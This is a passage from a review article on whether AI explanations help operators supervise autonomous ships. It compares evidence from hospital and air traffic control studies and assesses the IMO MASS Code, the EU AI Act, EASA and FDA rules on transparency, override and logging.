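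These trials took place on a loch, a river and a harbour basin, and did little to test the effects of weather. Semantic Lookout relies on a single forward camera and was not tested in glare, rain, spray or darkness. Camera-based explanations are likely to be least reliable in these conditions, when an operator watching the same feed is also least able to check them.

False alarms would add to the operator's work. Christensen and colleagues tested an automatic alert on still pictures. It detected all ten artificial hazards but also flagged about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary scenes. The alert can check a picture every one or two seconds, so at that false-alarm rate it would raise between 72 and 144 false alarms an hour if the checks were independent. Successive pictures look alike, so the alarms would probably come in clusters, giving the operator fewer separate incidents to handle. In each one,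 though, the operator could see a fluent description of a hazard that isn't there.

Crews and operators also have other jobs. On the loch, someone had to steer the relay vessel with separate software on a separate laptop, while another team handled the underwater vehicle from a boat. In Trondheim, participants had to imagine they were responsible for ten ferries, but they had only one vessel to watch and no other duties. They would probably have complained more strongly about long text if they had been watching all ten.

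### Ships in service

The vessels in these trials were small research craft, but commercial ships already carry navigation software with some of the same functions, and the companies behind it are planning to leave the bridge empty for part of a voyage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* described a South Korean study of this idea in June 2026. Avikus, whose navigation support system is standard equipment on new ships from its parent group HD Hyundai, is working with the shipping company Polaris and the classification society ABS, which assesses ship safety. They want to design a system that could sail a very large ore carrier with no one on the bridge in light traffic on the open ocean.

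Polaris will use data from the ship's operations to decide when crew must be on the bridge, taking into account how quickly they can respond. Avikus will set the technical requirements, and ABS will look for hazards and check compliance with the rules. The article mentions no test of what the system would tell an officer it called back to the bridge. The announcement may not cover everything the companies measure internally, and their study had only just begun.

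Explanations may be more useful on the open ocean than in a harbour, because an officer returning to the bridge may have minutes instead of seconds to read one if the system calls early enough. Polaris has to consider crew response times anyway, so it could also record how long an officer takes to describe the situation correctly, with and without the system's reason for the call.

Such data could influence international rules. The IMO adopted a voluntary MASS Code in May 2026 and plans a mandatory version for 2030, which Avikus expects real-world testing to help shape. If companies record only whether the ship kept clear of other traffic, their tests won't show whether explanations help the people who have to take over.

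## Evidence from hospitals and aviation

Hospital researchers have tested explanations on hundreds of clinicians, and European researchers have tested them on experienced air traffic controllers. The clinicians mostly judged prepared cases and the controllers handled simulated traffic, so these studies are not field evaluations either. But several compared the same advice with and without an explanation, which the trials on the water did not do.

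### A biased model with its reasons on display

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states answered a survey of written cases. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations, which highlighted parts of an image, and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one.

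Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent over their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023). This increase includes any effect of the predictions themselves, because the baseline had neither predictions nor explanations, so it does not measure the benefit of explanations alone.

The biased predictions are more informative about explanations. They lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 per cent, and explanations did not reduce the loss. The University of Michigan reports in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They were faithful in the most important respect, because they showed what the model was wrongly using. Faithful explanations are the first step towards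 a safer outcome, but here they did not lead clinicians to rely on the model appropriately.

Showing which part of an image a model relied on may not be enough, as Colin and colleagues suspected in their experiment with foxes. A clinician has to recognise the highlighted feature, decide that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discard an answer that may otherwise look reasonable, all of which takes far more effort than reading the answer.

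The explanations these clinicians saw contained a sign of the fault. A ship operator with a false radar echo on the screen would be worse off, because the planner's explanation for avoiding the nonexistent ship would contain no sign that the echo was false.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. This design helps separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the heatmap.

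| What the surgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan alone | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

If every surgeon read every scan under each condition, each row covers 875 readings. The prediction added about 45 correct readings. The heatmap added about seven more, which was not a statistically significant increase. The fixed order may have contributed to that increase, since the surgeons had more practice by the time they saw the heatmap.

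The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent of its sample, as having a low risk of bias, and this study is one of them. A study can have a low risk of bias without measuring decisions. Another of the eight asked 97 clinicians for their opinions of Grad-CAM heatmaps, which they rated highly for understandability and trust. A third found that people understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than two alternatives, but its 118 participants were not experts.

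The title of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* claims a benefit that the neurosurgeons did not get. However, all the advice in that survey study was correct. In the earlier formula for joint accuracy, p is then 1 and the result shrinks to:

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

Here *a* is the share of advice people accept and *h* is their accuracy when they reject it. Unless *h* is perfect, anything that persuades people to accept more advice, even an explanation with no useful content, will raise accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that accepting wrong advice has different consequences and recommend testing it. Their result shows that explanations can help people use good advice, which is useful, but a ship operator is on duty largely for cases where the advice is wrong.

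*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test that shipping researchers could borrow. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and chose a third time after seeing an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers made the explanation faulty by shuffling the contributions assigned to the patient's features. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations fit a rare but plausible patient, and the clinicians did not know about the fault.

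As in the staged ship-simulator test proposed earlier, a change at the third step can't come from new advice. The weakness is the outcome score, which combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so an explanation could raise the score by making a doctor surer of an unchanged dose. Explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy among the fraud analysts described earlier, so a maritime version of the study would need to report the two separately.

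### Controllers and their own way of solving a conflict

An en-route air traffic controller watches aircraft cruising through a sector of airspace. In the simulations described here, two aircraft are in conflict if they will come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The controller resolves the conflict by ordering a turn, a change of altitude or a change of speed. Software that proposes such orders has much in common with a ship's collision-avoidance system, including the use of the closest point of approach (CPA).

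Three projects funded by the SESAR programme tested explanations on this task. In the first, MAHALO, researchers asked whether controllers respond better to advice with reasons or to advice that resembles what they would have done themselves. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who averaged about 21 and 17 years' experience respectively.

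The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that detected conflicts and proposed turns. Its advice matched the controller's own earlier solutions, matched the group's solutions, or came from a model that optimised the route without considering controllers' habits. The advice was shown in three displays: the first gave only the new heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also added text giving the reason and the target closest point of approach (CPA).

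The extra information had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, workload and response time. If anything, responses became less favourable as the display showed more. It did matter whose solution the advice resembled, but the direction of the effect varied. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario.

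The "personal" advice was also only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model for each one, so they derived the advice from patterns in six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In the Italian scenario, with only the heading on display, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the advice built from their own choices. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but these mixed results don't support so strong a conclusion. An earlier project, MUFASA, supports the idea better. Its 16 controllers unknowingly received replays of their own solutions, which they accepted more often than other advice and responded to faster.

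A further analysis by Westin and colleagues helps explain why more information could reduce agreement. They divided the controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the target used in the optimised advice. In an Italian scenario with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the proposed distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The text showed controllers the software's target distance, and those who preferred a different distance adjusted the advice accordingly.

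This analysis is exploratory. Seven measures, three displays and two scenarios in each country give 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant, and about four would be expected to be significant by chance alone. Still, like the results from the officers in Jose's study, the analysis gives a reason not to judge an explanation by how often people accept the advice.

MAHALO provides little evidence about how well controllers catch errors, because the advice differed in style and none of it was deliberately unsafe. The controllers also saw each of the same two conflicts nine times. The researchers could rotate the map to disguise the repeats, but a controller who recognised a conflict would have had less need for an explanation.

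### The preference for a plain solution

ARTIMATION compared showing a solution to an air traffic conflict on its own with explaining it in either of two ways. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training at a French aviation school. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew the solution they would give.

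Even the plain display, which the researchers called a "black box", showed the new tracks, the smallest distance between the aircraft, and the sequence of orders to give. A heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would cause a conflict. A storyboard instead showed the solution in steps, with a less efficient alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

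All 11 experts and six of the 10 students preferred the plain "black box" display, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Some also warned that the heat map could hide traffic on the radar and that the storyboard might distract them from the rest of the sector. The black box corresponds roughly to the first layer of van de Merwe's ship display, so the experts' choice supports showing what the software will do without explaining it.

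Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, viewed the heat map more favourably, apparently based on the same 21 people. Brain recordings indicated a lower workload with the heat map than with the plain display (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use it (p = 0.048). The result on willingness contradicts the earlier paper, in which responses to the same two questionnaire items favoured the plain display (p = 0.033). The later paper also repeats the finding that the experts preferred the plain display in interviews.

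Neither questionnaire result deserves much weight until the researchers reconcile the two analyses. The brain recordings are harder to dismiss, but less mental effort can mean either that a display is clear or that people are checking less. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but these results do not establish either effect. Although participants drew a solution to every conflict, both papers assess work performance by asking people how much they thought the tool would help.

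ARTIMATION also tried SHAP, LIME and a related method to explain predicted take-off delays. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that controllers found one method easier to use than the others. However, they criticised all three because the charts listed the factors that had influenced the prediction without conveying why those factors mattered to the controllers' work.

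### Reliable advice before reasons

TAPAS had the most realistic simulator of the three projects. Valle, Lema and colleagues connected their software to Spain's operational air traffic control platform, loaded it with recorded traffic from 2019, and had someone play the pilots (*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*). Spanish operational staff (the paper doesn't state how many) took part in two three-day exercises, and the researchers collected their views through questionnaires, debriefings and observation.

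One exercise concerned next-day planning, in which staff delay or reroute flights to keep sectors from becoming overcrowded. A decision tree that imitated the planning software gave reasons for each flight's delay. Staff found the explanations appropriate but more detailed than the job required, and thought such detail would be more useful for certification and training. They already relied on an automatic system for allocating delays because it worked, even though they could not see how it made its decisions.

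The other exercise covered conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. Controllers saw which aircraft were in conflict, when and how closely they would pass, and a ranked list of solutions. They said this was enough, and that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding in the time available. Valle and colleagues conclude that, for this task, reliable solutions matter more than explanations.

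That is a reasonable reading of what the controllers said, but the exercise did not compare a display that gave reasons with one that did not. The researchers decided beforehand to leave reasons out because they expected conflicts and solutions to be self-explanatory. The findings also closely resemble those in the SESAR presentation on explainability described at the start. The two probably draw on the same simulations, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

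In some TAPAS runs, the software malfunctioned while it was acting by itself and the controller was only monitoring it. The other two projects did not test this kind of failure. The controllers noticed every malfunction and took over. Valle and colleagues point out that this was to be expected of well-trained staff, and the controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode that skill.

### Reasons for the report

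Fennedy and colleagues studied what air traffic controllers need from explanations rather than testing a finished display. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined an AI system proposing a solution in a busy sector, then considered 11 situations in which they might want an explanation.

All eight participants wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They needed an explanation less when the advice matched their own assessment. The participants were answering about an imagined system, and one of the researchers, Hilburn, also worked on MAHALO. Still, most of these uses come after the conflict is over, when there is time to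 read.

A more recent design follows the same division. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) built a timeline that links each conflict to the strategy the software chose and the changes it made to the aircraft's plans. Instructors and controllers can replay it after a simulated session to judge whether the choices match expert practice. The designers judged, without a comparison, that this much detail is an unnecessary burden during routine operations.

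### How the work differs from supervising ships

Whether these findings apply at sea depends on the conditions in which people use the advice. The descriptions below are generalisations, and conditions in a crowded emergency department or harbour can be quite different.

| | Hospital diagnosis | En-route air traffic control | Supervising ships from ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often minutes or hours, but less in an emergency | Up to about ten minutes after detection, often much less | Under a minute in close quarters, many minutes on the open ocean |
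| Feedback on errors | Later tests or the patient's recovery, which another doctor may see | Radar soon shows whether the aircraft stayed apart | Often ambiguous, because the other ship may also have moved |
| Cases per person | Many patients or scans | Many aircraft at once | Currently about one vessel, with few close encounters in open water |
| Second opinion | A colleague or another test | A second controller, and the pilots | The other ship by radio, or a colleague ashore who may be busy |

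How often people receive advice affects how they learn when to trust it. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a controller who receives 50 per shift would get a wrong one every two shifts on average, while a ship's operator who receives two per watch would get one every 50 watches and might not recognise it. TAPAS staff expected trust to grow through constant use, but an operator at sea could use a system for months and still have little basis for judging its errors.

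Second opinions are harder to compare because experiments tend to remove them. Air traffic controllers usually work in pairs, with one planning traffic and the other speaking to the aircraft, but the TAPAS trials left out the planner. Pilots can also question a controller's order, whereas nobody aboard an unmanned ship can object when a remote operator approves a turn. The three officers in Jose's study who wanted to radio the other ships were seeking information that a pilot or colleague supplies in aviation.

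### Which findings carry over to sea

The hospital result about wrong advice is the most important one for shipping. Jabbour's clinicians were judging illnesses they routinely treat, yet explanations that exposed the model's fault did not protect them from its wrong advice. Operators ashore get poorer feedback and often have less time, so a shipping company has no grounds to assume that they would do better. Training might help, because an operator who has practised with false echoes may learn which signs to look for. Researchers could check this with the method of the insulin test, giving operators the same advice with a genuine reason and with a faulty one.

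The experts' preference for a plain solution probably also applies to simple encounters, which is consistent with the officer in Jose's study who ignored the reason for an obvious turn. The evidence on crowded traffic is mixed. ARTIMATION's controllers thought AI advice would be most useful with three or more aircraft, but expected the heat map and storyboard to be less useful in those situations. Van de Merwe's navigators, however, kept their understanding of complex traffic when the display showed more of the system's reasoning.

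The navigators' result and the controllers' objection could both be right, because van de Merwe and colleagues measured understanding, whereas the controllers were predicting what they would have time for on duty. The navigators' result is the better guide to what an explanation can do, but the controllers' objection suggests that it will fail when time is short. An experiment that gave navigators the same crowded encounter with four minutes to decide and then with 40 seconds would show when explanations stop helping.

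Matching advice to an operator's personal style is less useful at sea than in air traffic control. Controllers can choose which aircraft to move and in which direction, while the COLREGs specify which vessel gives way and often which way to turn. Navigators still differ over how early to turn and how much room to leave, so a display should show the intended passing distance, as MAHALO's fullest display did. Imitating the operator also carries a risk that the acceptance ratings don't measure. If the software copies a navigator's habit of turning late, it will agree with the navigator even when the navigator is wrong, and the ship will lose one of its few checks on the navigator's judgment.

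The TAPAS controllers successfully took over from faulty software, but this is the finding least likely to transfer to autonomous ships. They knew the airspace, had controlled aircraft by hand until recently, and were taking part in an exercise meant to test the system. An operator called to an unfamiliar ship after hours of quiet monitoring has none of those advantages.

Explanations used before or after a decision transfer more easily to ships, because the time limit hardly matters. A shipping company can explain a proposed route the day before departure, as the Spanish planners' software did for flight delays. After a watch, an instructor can replay an encounter and show the software's reasons, including the manoeuvres it rejected, beside the radar picture. The operator can learn, for example, that the system tends to turn late for small boats, and then watch for this on the next crossing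 without reading anything.

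## What regulators require

Regulators use the words "explainability" and "transparency" for four different demands. In the earlier example, a ship starts a 12-degree turn to starboard without waiting for approval. Its operator needs information about the turn in time to act, and a control to override it. If the ship hits something, accident investigators need records of what the software detected and decided. Before approving the ship, the authority responsible needs evidence of how it will behave in traffic it has not yet met.

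A system can meet one of the four demands without meeting the others. A complete log doesn't help an operator who has 40 seconds to decide, and an operator with an override button still needs to know when to press it. Only the demand for information concerns what the operator understands, and it is the hardest to write as a rule or check in a survey.

### The first global code for autonomous ships

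The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code supplements SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" throughout. It excludes passenger ships, so it would not cover a passenger ferry like the one designed for Trondheim.

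The Code applies to a cargo ship only if the ship's technology supports or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, and if the flag state (the government that registers the ship) judges that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. Navigation support on a ship with a full bridge crew may therefore fall outside the Code.

The voluntary period lets governments try out the Code before it becomes binding. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the IMO will develop a mandatory version in 2028, expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and plans to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The IMO will use the results of an "experience-building phase" to develop that version. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a working group for its December 2026 session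 to develop this phase, so the Code took effect before the IMO had settled what experience governments should collect.

The adopted text refers to "modes of operation", which describe whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. It does not use the four degrees of autonomy described at the start, although Morgan (2026) wrote in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that it covers all four. The mode can differ between functions and change during a voyage. For example, a ship might avoid collisions by itself on the open ocean but be moored by a remote operator. A record attached to the ship's certificate lists who or what performs each function, who supervises it and from where. This record is more useful to a display designer than one label for the whole ship, because an operator needs different information to supervise a turn than to steer.

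### What operators should know and be able to stop

Under the Code, remote operators and any crew responsible for the ship should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene. They should get "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness before they take control. The IMO defines situational awareness much as Endsley does, but it doesn't specify how many seconds count as ample time or how to measure whether an operator has reached any of the three levels.

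Some of the Code's more specific provisions address problems that appeared in earlier studies. In Trondheim, participants weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. The Code calls for a clear indication, both ashore and aboard, of where the ship is being controlled from. That would only partly have helped them, because a label such as "control: ship" doesn't show whether the software is carrying out a manoeuvre or proposing one.

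The provisions on alerts come closer to what operators need. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert, and operators should be able to tell which of several alerts is most urgent. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which would fit the earlier example of jamming that disrupts three vessels at once. An audible alert should also lead the operator to a display that gives, on request, at least the cause of the alert. This is the closest the Code comes to an explanation on demand, but it applies only to alerts, and a routine turn to avoid another ship may not trigger one.

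The override provision is the easiest to test. The control should be simple to operate, work independently of the system it overrides, and let the operator take over immediately. A surveyor can activate the control and time the response, but an operator who has to understand the traffic first may need more than 20 seconds to take over.

The Code nevertheless expects operators to be always ready and able to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". None of the takeover studies supports this expectation, particularly when one operator supervises several vessels. The IMO does recognise that workload can change after approval. If a remote operations centre is approved to control one ship and adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. As part of that review, it could ask for new evidence about what operators notice and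 how quickly they respond.

### When the ship reaches its limits

A ship's approval depends on its "operational envelope", the conditions in which it can operate safely, such as a maximum wind speed or traffic density. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position. The IMO wants this response to be testable and to avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. The ship should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state and raise an alert if it cannot enter one.

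The fallback rules protect against problems that the ship can detect. A false radar echo may not be one of them, because the ship can turn to avoid it without leaving its operating envelope. That would not trigger a fallback and might not trigger an alert. The ship reacts even less to a fishing boat that its radar has missed. In both cases the operator may be the only remaining check, and the fallback rules do not help them.

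### Explainability as documentation

The Code's one paragraph on explainability, 10.4, states that software should be transparent and explainable throughout its operational life and for all decision-making processes, so that "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it works in operation. The IMO mentions auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation as ways to achieve this, but the paragraph says little about the operator's screen.

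A developer could meet much of this with a technical file and a training course. The chapter of definitions covers neither "transparency" nor "explainability", so authorities could differ on what "all decision-making processes" means. A strict authority might require the developer to explain every turn, which would be difficult for Gjærum's docking network, while a lenient one might accept a description of how the network learned.

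The approval process requires more concrete evidence. The applicant submits a description of the planned operation, risk assessments, a list of which tasks fall to people and which to software, and a test plan. The task list should let the flag state evaluate operators' expected workload and the cognitive support they receive. Testing may include simulation, but simulation should not replace full-scale tests. A provisional certificate can allow the ship to operate in a limited area while those full-scale tests continue.

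The testing plan should cover faults, fallback states, and incorrect and unexpected inputs, which could include a false echo. But these items concern how the system reacts, so the company could record that the ship turned as designed but not whether the operator noticed there was nothing to avoid.

The closest the IMO comes to requiring a field evaluation is a provision that, before certification, remote operators "should be actively involved in the system validation phase in real-case scenarios". The provision does not specify a number of operators, a measure of performance or a comparison with a display that lacks explanations, so having three operators attend a demonstration and call the screen clear might be enough.

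Flag states can leave surveys and certificates to recognised organisations, usually classification societies such as DNV. DNV's news summary, *IMO MSC 111*, presents the Code as goal-based and non-mandatory. DNV also has its own guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV-CG-0264, and a family of class notations called AROS. A notation is a formal statement that a ship meets a particular set of the society's rules. AROS distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, and applies these categories to functions such as navigation. A notation is evidence for approval, but a shipowner can't infer from it how well operators understand the display.

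### What investigators can recover

The Code is more precise about records. Systems should log enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decision-making where these apply. The IMO sets a minimum storage period of 30 days and wants investigators to receive the data on request. Data stored aboard should survive an accident, and a remote operations centre should keep its own data in tamper-proof storage.

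In February 2026, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS (the international association of classification societies) checked the draft for consistency and suggested amendments in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026). Their submission included wording on navigation records and on storing fallback events for casualty investigations. The adopted provisions on data logging don't mention fallback states separately, though a complete record would have to include them.

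A stored explanation is a poor substitute for such a record because, as in the earlier planner example, it can leave out a second cause that would have produced the same turn. The log would also need the raw sensor data, the list of tracked vessels and the planner's scores for the manoeuvres it rejected. To judge the operator's actions, the investigator would need to know what the operator's screen showed and when. The Code's wording is broad enough to include these items but doesn't list them, so two manufacturers could store very different data and both claim a complete record.

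Frequent software changes also make decisions harder to reproduce. An investigator can usually repeat a planner's decision by running the same version with the same inputs. But if a vision-language model on an outside company's servers chose the manoeuvre, the company may have withdrawn that model by the time the inquiry starts. Even if the model is still available, it may give a different answer on a second run. The original output and the image it was based on may then be the only evidence left.

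Thirty days is also short for learning from near misses. After a collision, someone saves the data at once, but a pattern of late turns around small boats may emerge only after several months. A company that wants to replay encounters for training, or compare operators' responses before and after a software update, would have to keep its logs longer than the minimum.

### Europe's AI Act and ships

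The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes all four demands of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. The design must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and other articles require technical documentation and an assessment before sale.

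Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. It applies to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where the explanation goes to the applicant, who doesn't supervise the system. It therefore meets none of the four demands described here. A lender can explain a refused loan weeks after the decision, but an operator needs to know why a ship is turning while it is turning.

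A 2026 amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

Most of these duties will not apply directly to ships. The Act as adopted lists the directive on marine equipment in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts products in that section from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. Instead, Article 105 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. Operators of EU ships could benefit indirectly from Articles 13 and 14, but only after the Commission has adopted such standards.

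The directive covers equipment placed on board, so it probably doesn't cover software in a control room ashore. Annex III probably classes a program that sorts job applications as high-risk, but it doesn't obviously cover the control room software. Its entry on critical infrastructure lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not shipping. A program ashore that advises an operator about a collision may therefore not count as high-risk.

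### Aviation and medicine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes kinds of explanation more carefully than the IMO does. Its non-binding *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. One group of objectives concerns explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators, including recording the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. Another concerns explanations for pilots, controllers and other users during operations.

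For each output, a manufacturer should first establish whether the user needs an explanation. If so, it should decide when the explanation appears, considering how urgent the situation is. The explanation should let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. This approach fits the evidence from air traffic control, where controllers mostly wanted reasons after a conflict. Enabling users to judge the decision is also more demanding than wording the explanation clearly, because a manufacturer can hardly demonstrate it without asking users to judge some decisions, including wrong ones.

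In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published the guiding principles *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations and, when available, its logic. They treat explainability as one part of transparency and recommend designing the information around the people who need it. Manufacturers can follow much of this advice by putting the information in a leaflet or on a website, where a doctor may never see it while treating a patient.

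The FDA asks for more in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a general guidance document that is not about AI. It recommends that manufacturers test the final design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. In realistic simulated conditions, participants carry out the tasks in which an error could cause serious harm, and the manufacturer investigates any mistakes. If a display would mislead one user in ten, the chance that it misleads at least one of 15 participants is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent.

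This test is more rigorous than attending a demonstration, but fifteen people are too few to measure a small improvement, and the guidance doesn't call for a comparison with and without explanations. A usability test would reveal harm like that caused by biased advice in Jabbour's study only if the manufacturer included wrong predictions among the tasks.

The table sorts the main rules by the demand they make.

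| Rule | Demand | Proof with users |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Code, oversight and controllability (8.7, 10.7) | Information for the operator; override | None specified |
| MASS Code, override (16.5) | Override | None; a surveyor can test the control |
| MASS Code, data logging (9.10) | Records for investigators | None |
| MASS Code, explainability (10.4) | Mainly evidence for approval | None |
| MASS Code, validation (9.12) | Evidence for approval | Operators take part, but no result is specified |
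| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for the operator, through the organisation using the system | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Information for the operator; override | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation for the person affected | None |
| EASA guidance | Information for the operator; records; evidence for approval | Implied, because users should be able to judge a decision from its explanation |
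| FDA transparency principles | Information for the operator | None specified |
| FDA human-factors guidance | Evidence for approval | At least 15 people from each user group, in simulated use |

### A display that meets the wording

Suppose a ship turns to starboard because of a false echo. The screen ashore shows the planned track, a large override button and the message "Turning starboard for ship ahead. Collision avoidance active. All systems normal". It also shows that control lies with the ship, and a menu leads to the system's full analysis. Every statement is accurate except "ship ahead", and the software cannot detect that error.

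This display does well against the individual provisions of the MASS Code. It promptly shows the operator the task and its status, and the operator can open the analysis, see where control lies and take over at once. The log records every step. During validation, operators tried the screen with real traffic and found it easy to use. Yet the message adds nothing to what a navigator could work out from the track and the target on the radar picture, and "all systems normal" gives the operator a reason not to look further.

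A strict flag state could still object. Under paragraph 10.7, operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, and this operator cannot. But the same sentence gives "timely indicators of task status" as the means of verification, so the manufacturer could argue that it provided what the IMO asked for, even though a status indicator shows only that the collision-avoidance system is running and cannot confirm that the vessel it is avoiding exists.

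The flag state would have a better argument under the provision on situational awareness, which concerns what the operator knows. An operator who thinks there is a ship where there is none has misperceived the surroundings. But the flag state would discover this only by feeding a false echo into the system and asking operators what they saw, a test the Code permits but does not require.

If Article 14 of the AI Act applied to ships, it would probably not catch the fault either, because the operator can understand the message and override the turn, and the manual can warn about automation bias. EASA's objective is harder to meet, since the message doesn't help the user judge whether the turn is appropriate. A test modelled on the FDA's approach would also expose the problem if one of the tasks was to spot a false target. If the display showed "Radar only, no camera match", each of these tests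 could reveal whether operators understood the warning and acted on it.

### Goals or detailed rules

The MASS Code is goal-based, so it mostly describes what a ship should achieve and leaves the method to its designers. Morgan argues that the technology is changing faster than regulation normally does, so a detailed code written today could be obsolete before it became mandatory. Under the planned timetable, the mandatory Code will enter into force nearly six years after the adoption of the voluntary one. Regulators also have little experience to draw on. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, few ships so far operate by remote control or without a crew, although trials are increasing.

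The research on explanations also supports setting goals rather than detailed rules about displays. Such rules would have turned plausible but untested ideas into law. Reasons slowed van de Merwe's navigators and add little when a turn is obvious, so a rule requiring a written reason for every turn would have been a mistake. Judging by Pharmer's experiment, requiring a confidence score would have been no better.

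A disadvantage of goals is that people can interpret them differently. One flag state can take "ample", "sufficient", "timely" or "appropriate" to mean 20 seconds, and another can take it to mean two minutes. Shipowners can choose where to register their ships, so a demanding authority may lose business to a lenient one. An operator could also have to supervise two ships whose displays meet the same goal in incompatible ways. Small authorities may lack the specialists to question a manufacturer's claims about human performance.

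The Code's provisions on what operators understand are among the hardest to enforce, partly because of its structure. For navigation and remote operations, the IMO adds "expected performances" to the goals. One example is an override that works independently of the system it controls. The main provisions on human oversight and explainability are in an earlier part of the Code, which contains general principles without expected performances.

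Regulators could keep the goals but require stronger evidence that systems meet them. Manufacturers could still use a sentence, a coloured symbol or a fast-forward of the traffic, but operators would have to show in a prescribed test that they could tell sound manoeuvres from unsound ones in the time available. The FDA's usability guidance already works roughly this way, because it specifies who takes part and which tasks matter without dictating the screen's design.

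A flag state could introduce such a test before 2032, because the MASS Code requires it to agree on evaluation criteria with the company seeking approval. One criterion could be how often operators detect a false target before the ship turns. The flag state would have to decide how many misses to accept, since no current rule sets that number. The Code's standard for comparison is a conventional ship, but that comparison is of little help until someone measures how often officers on a bridge miss the same false target.

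## How to design a field evaluation

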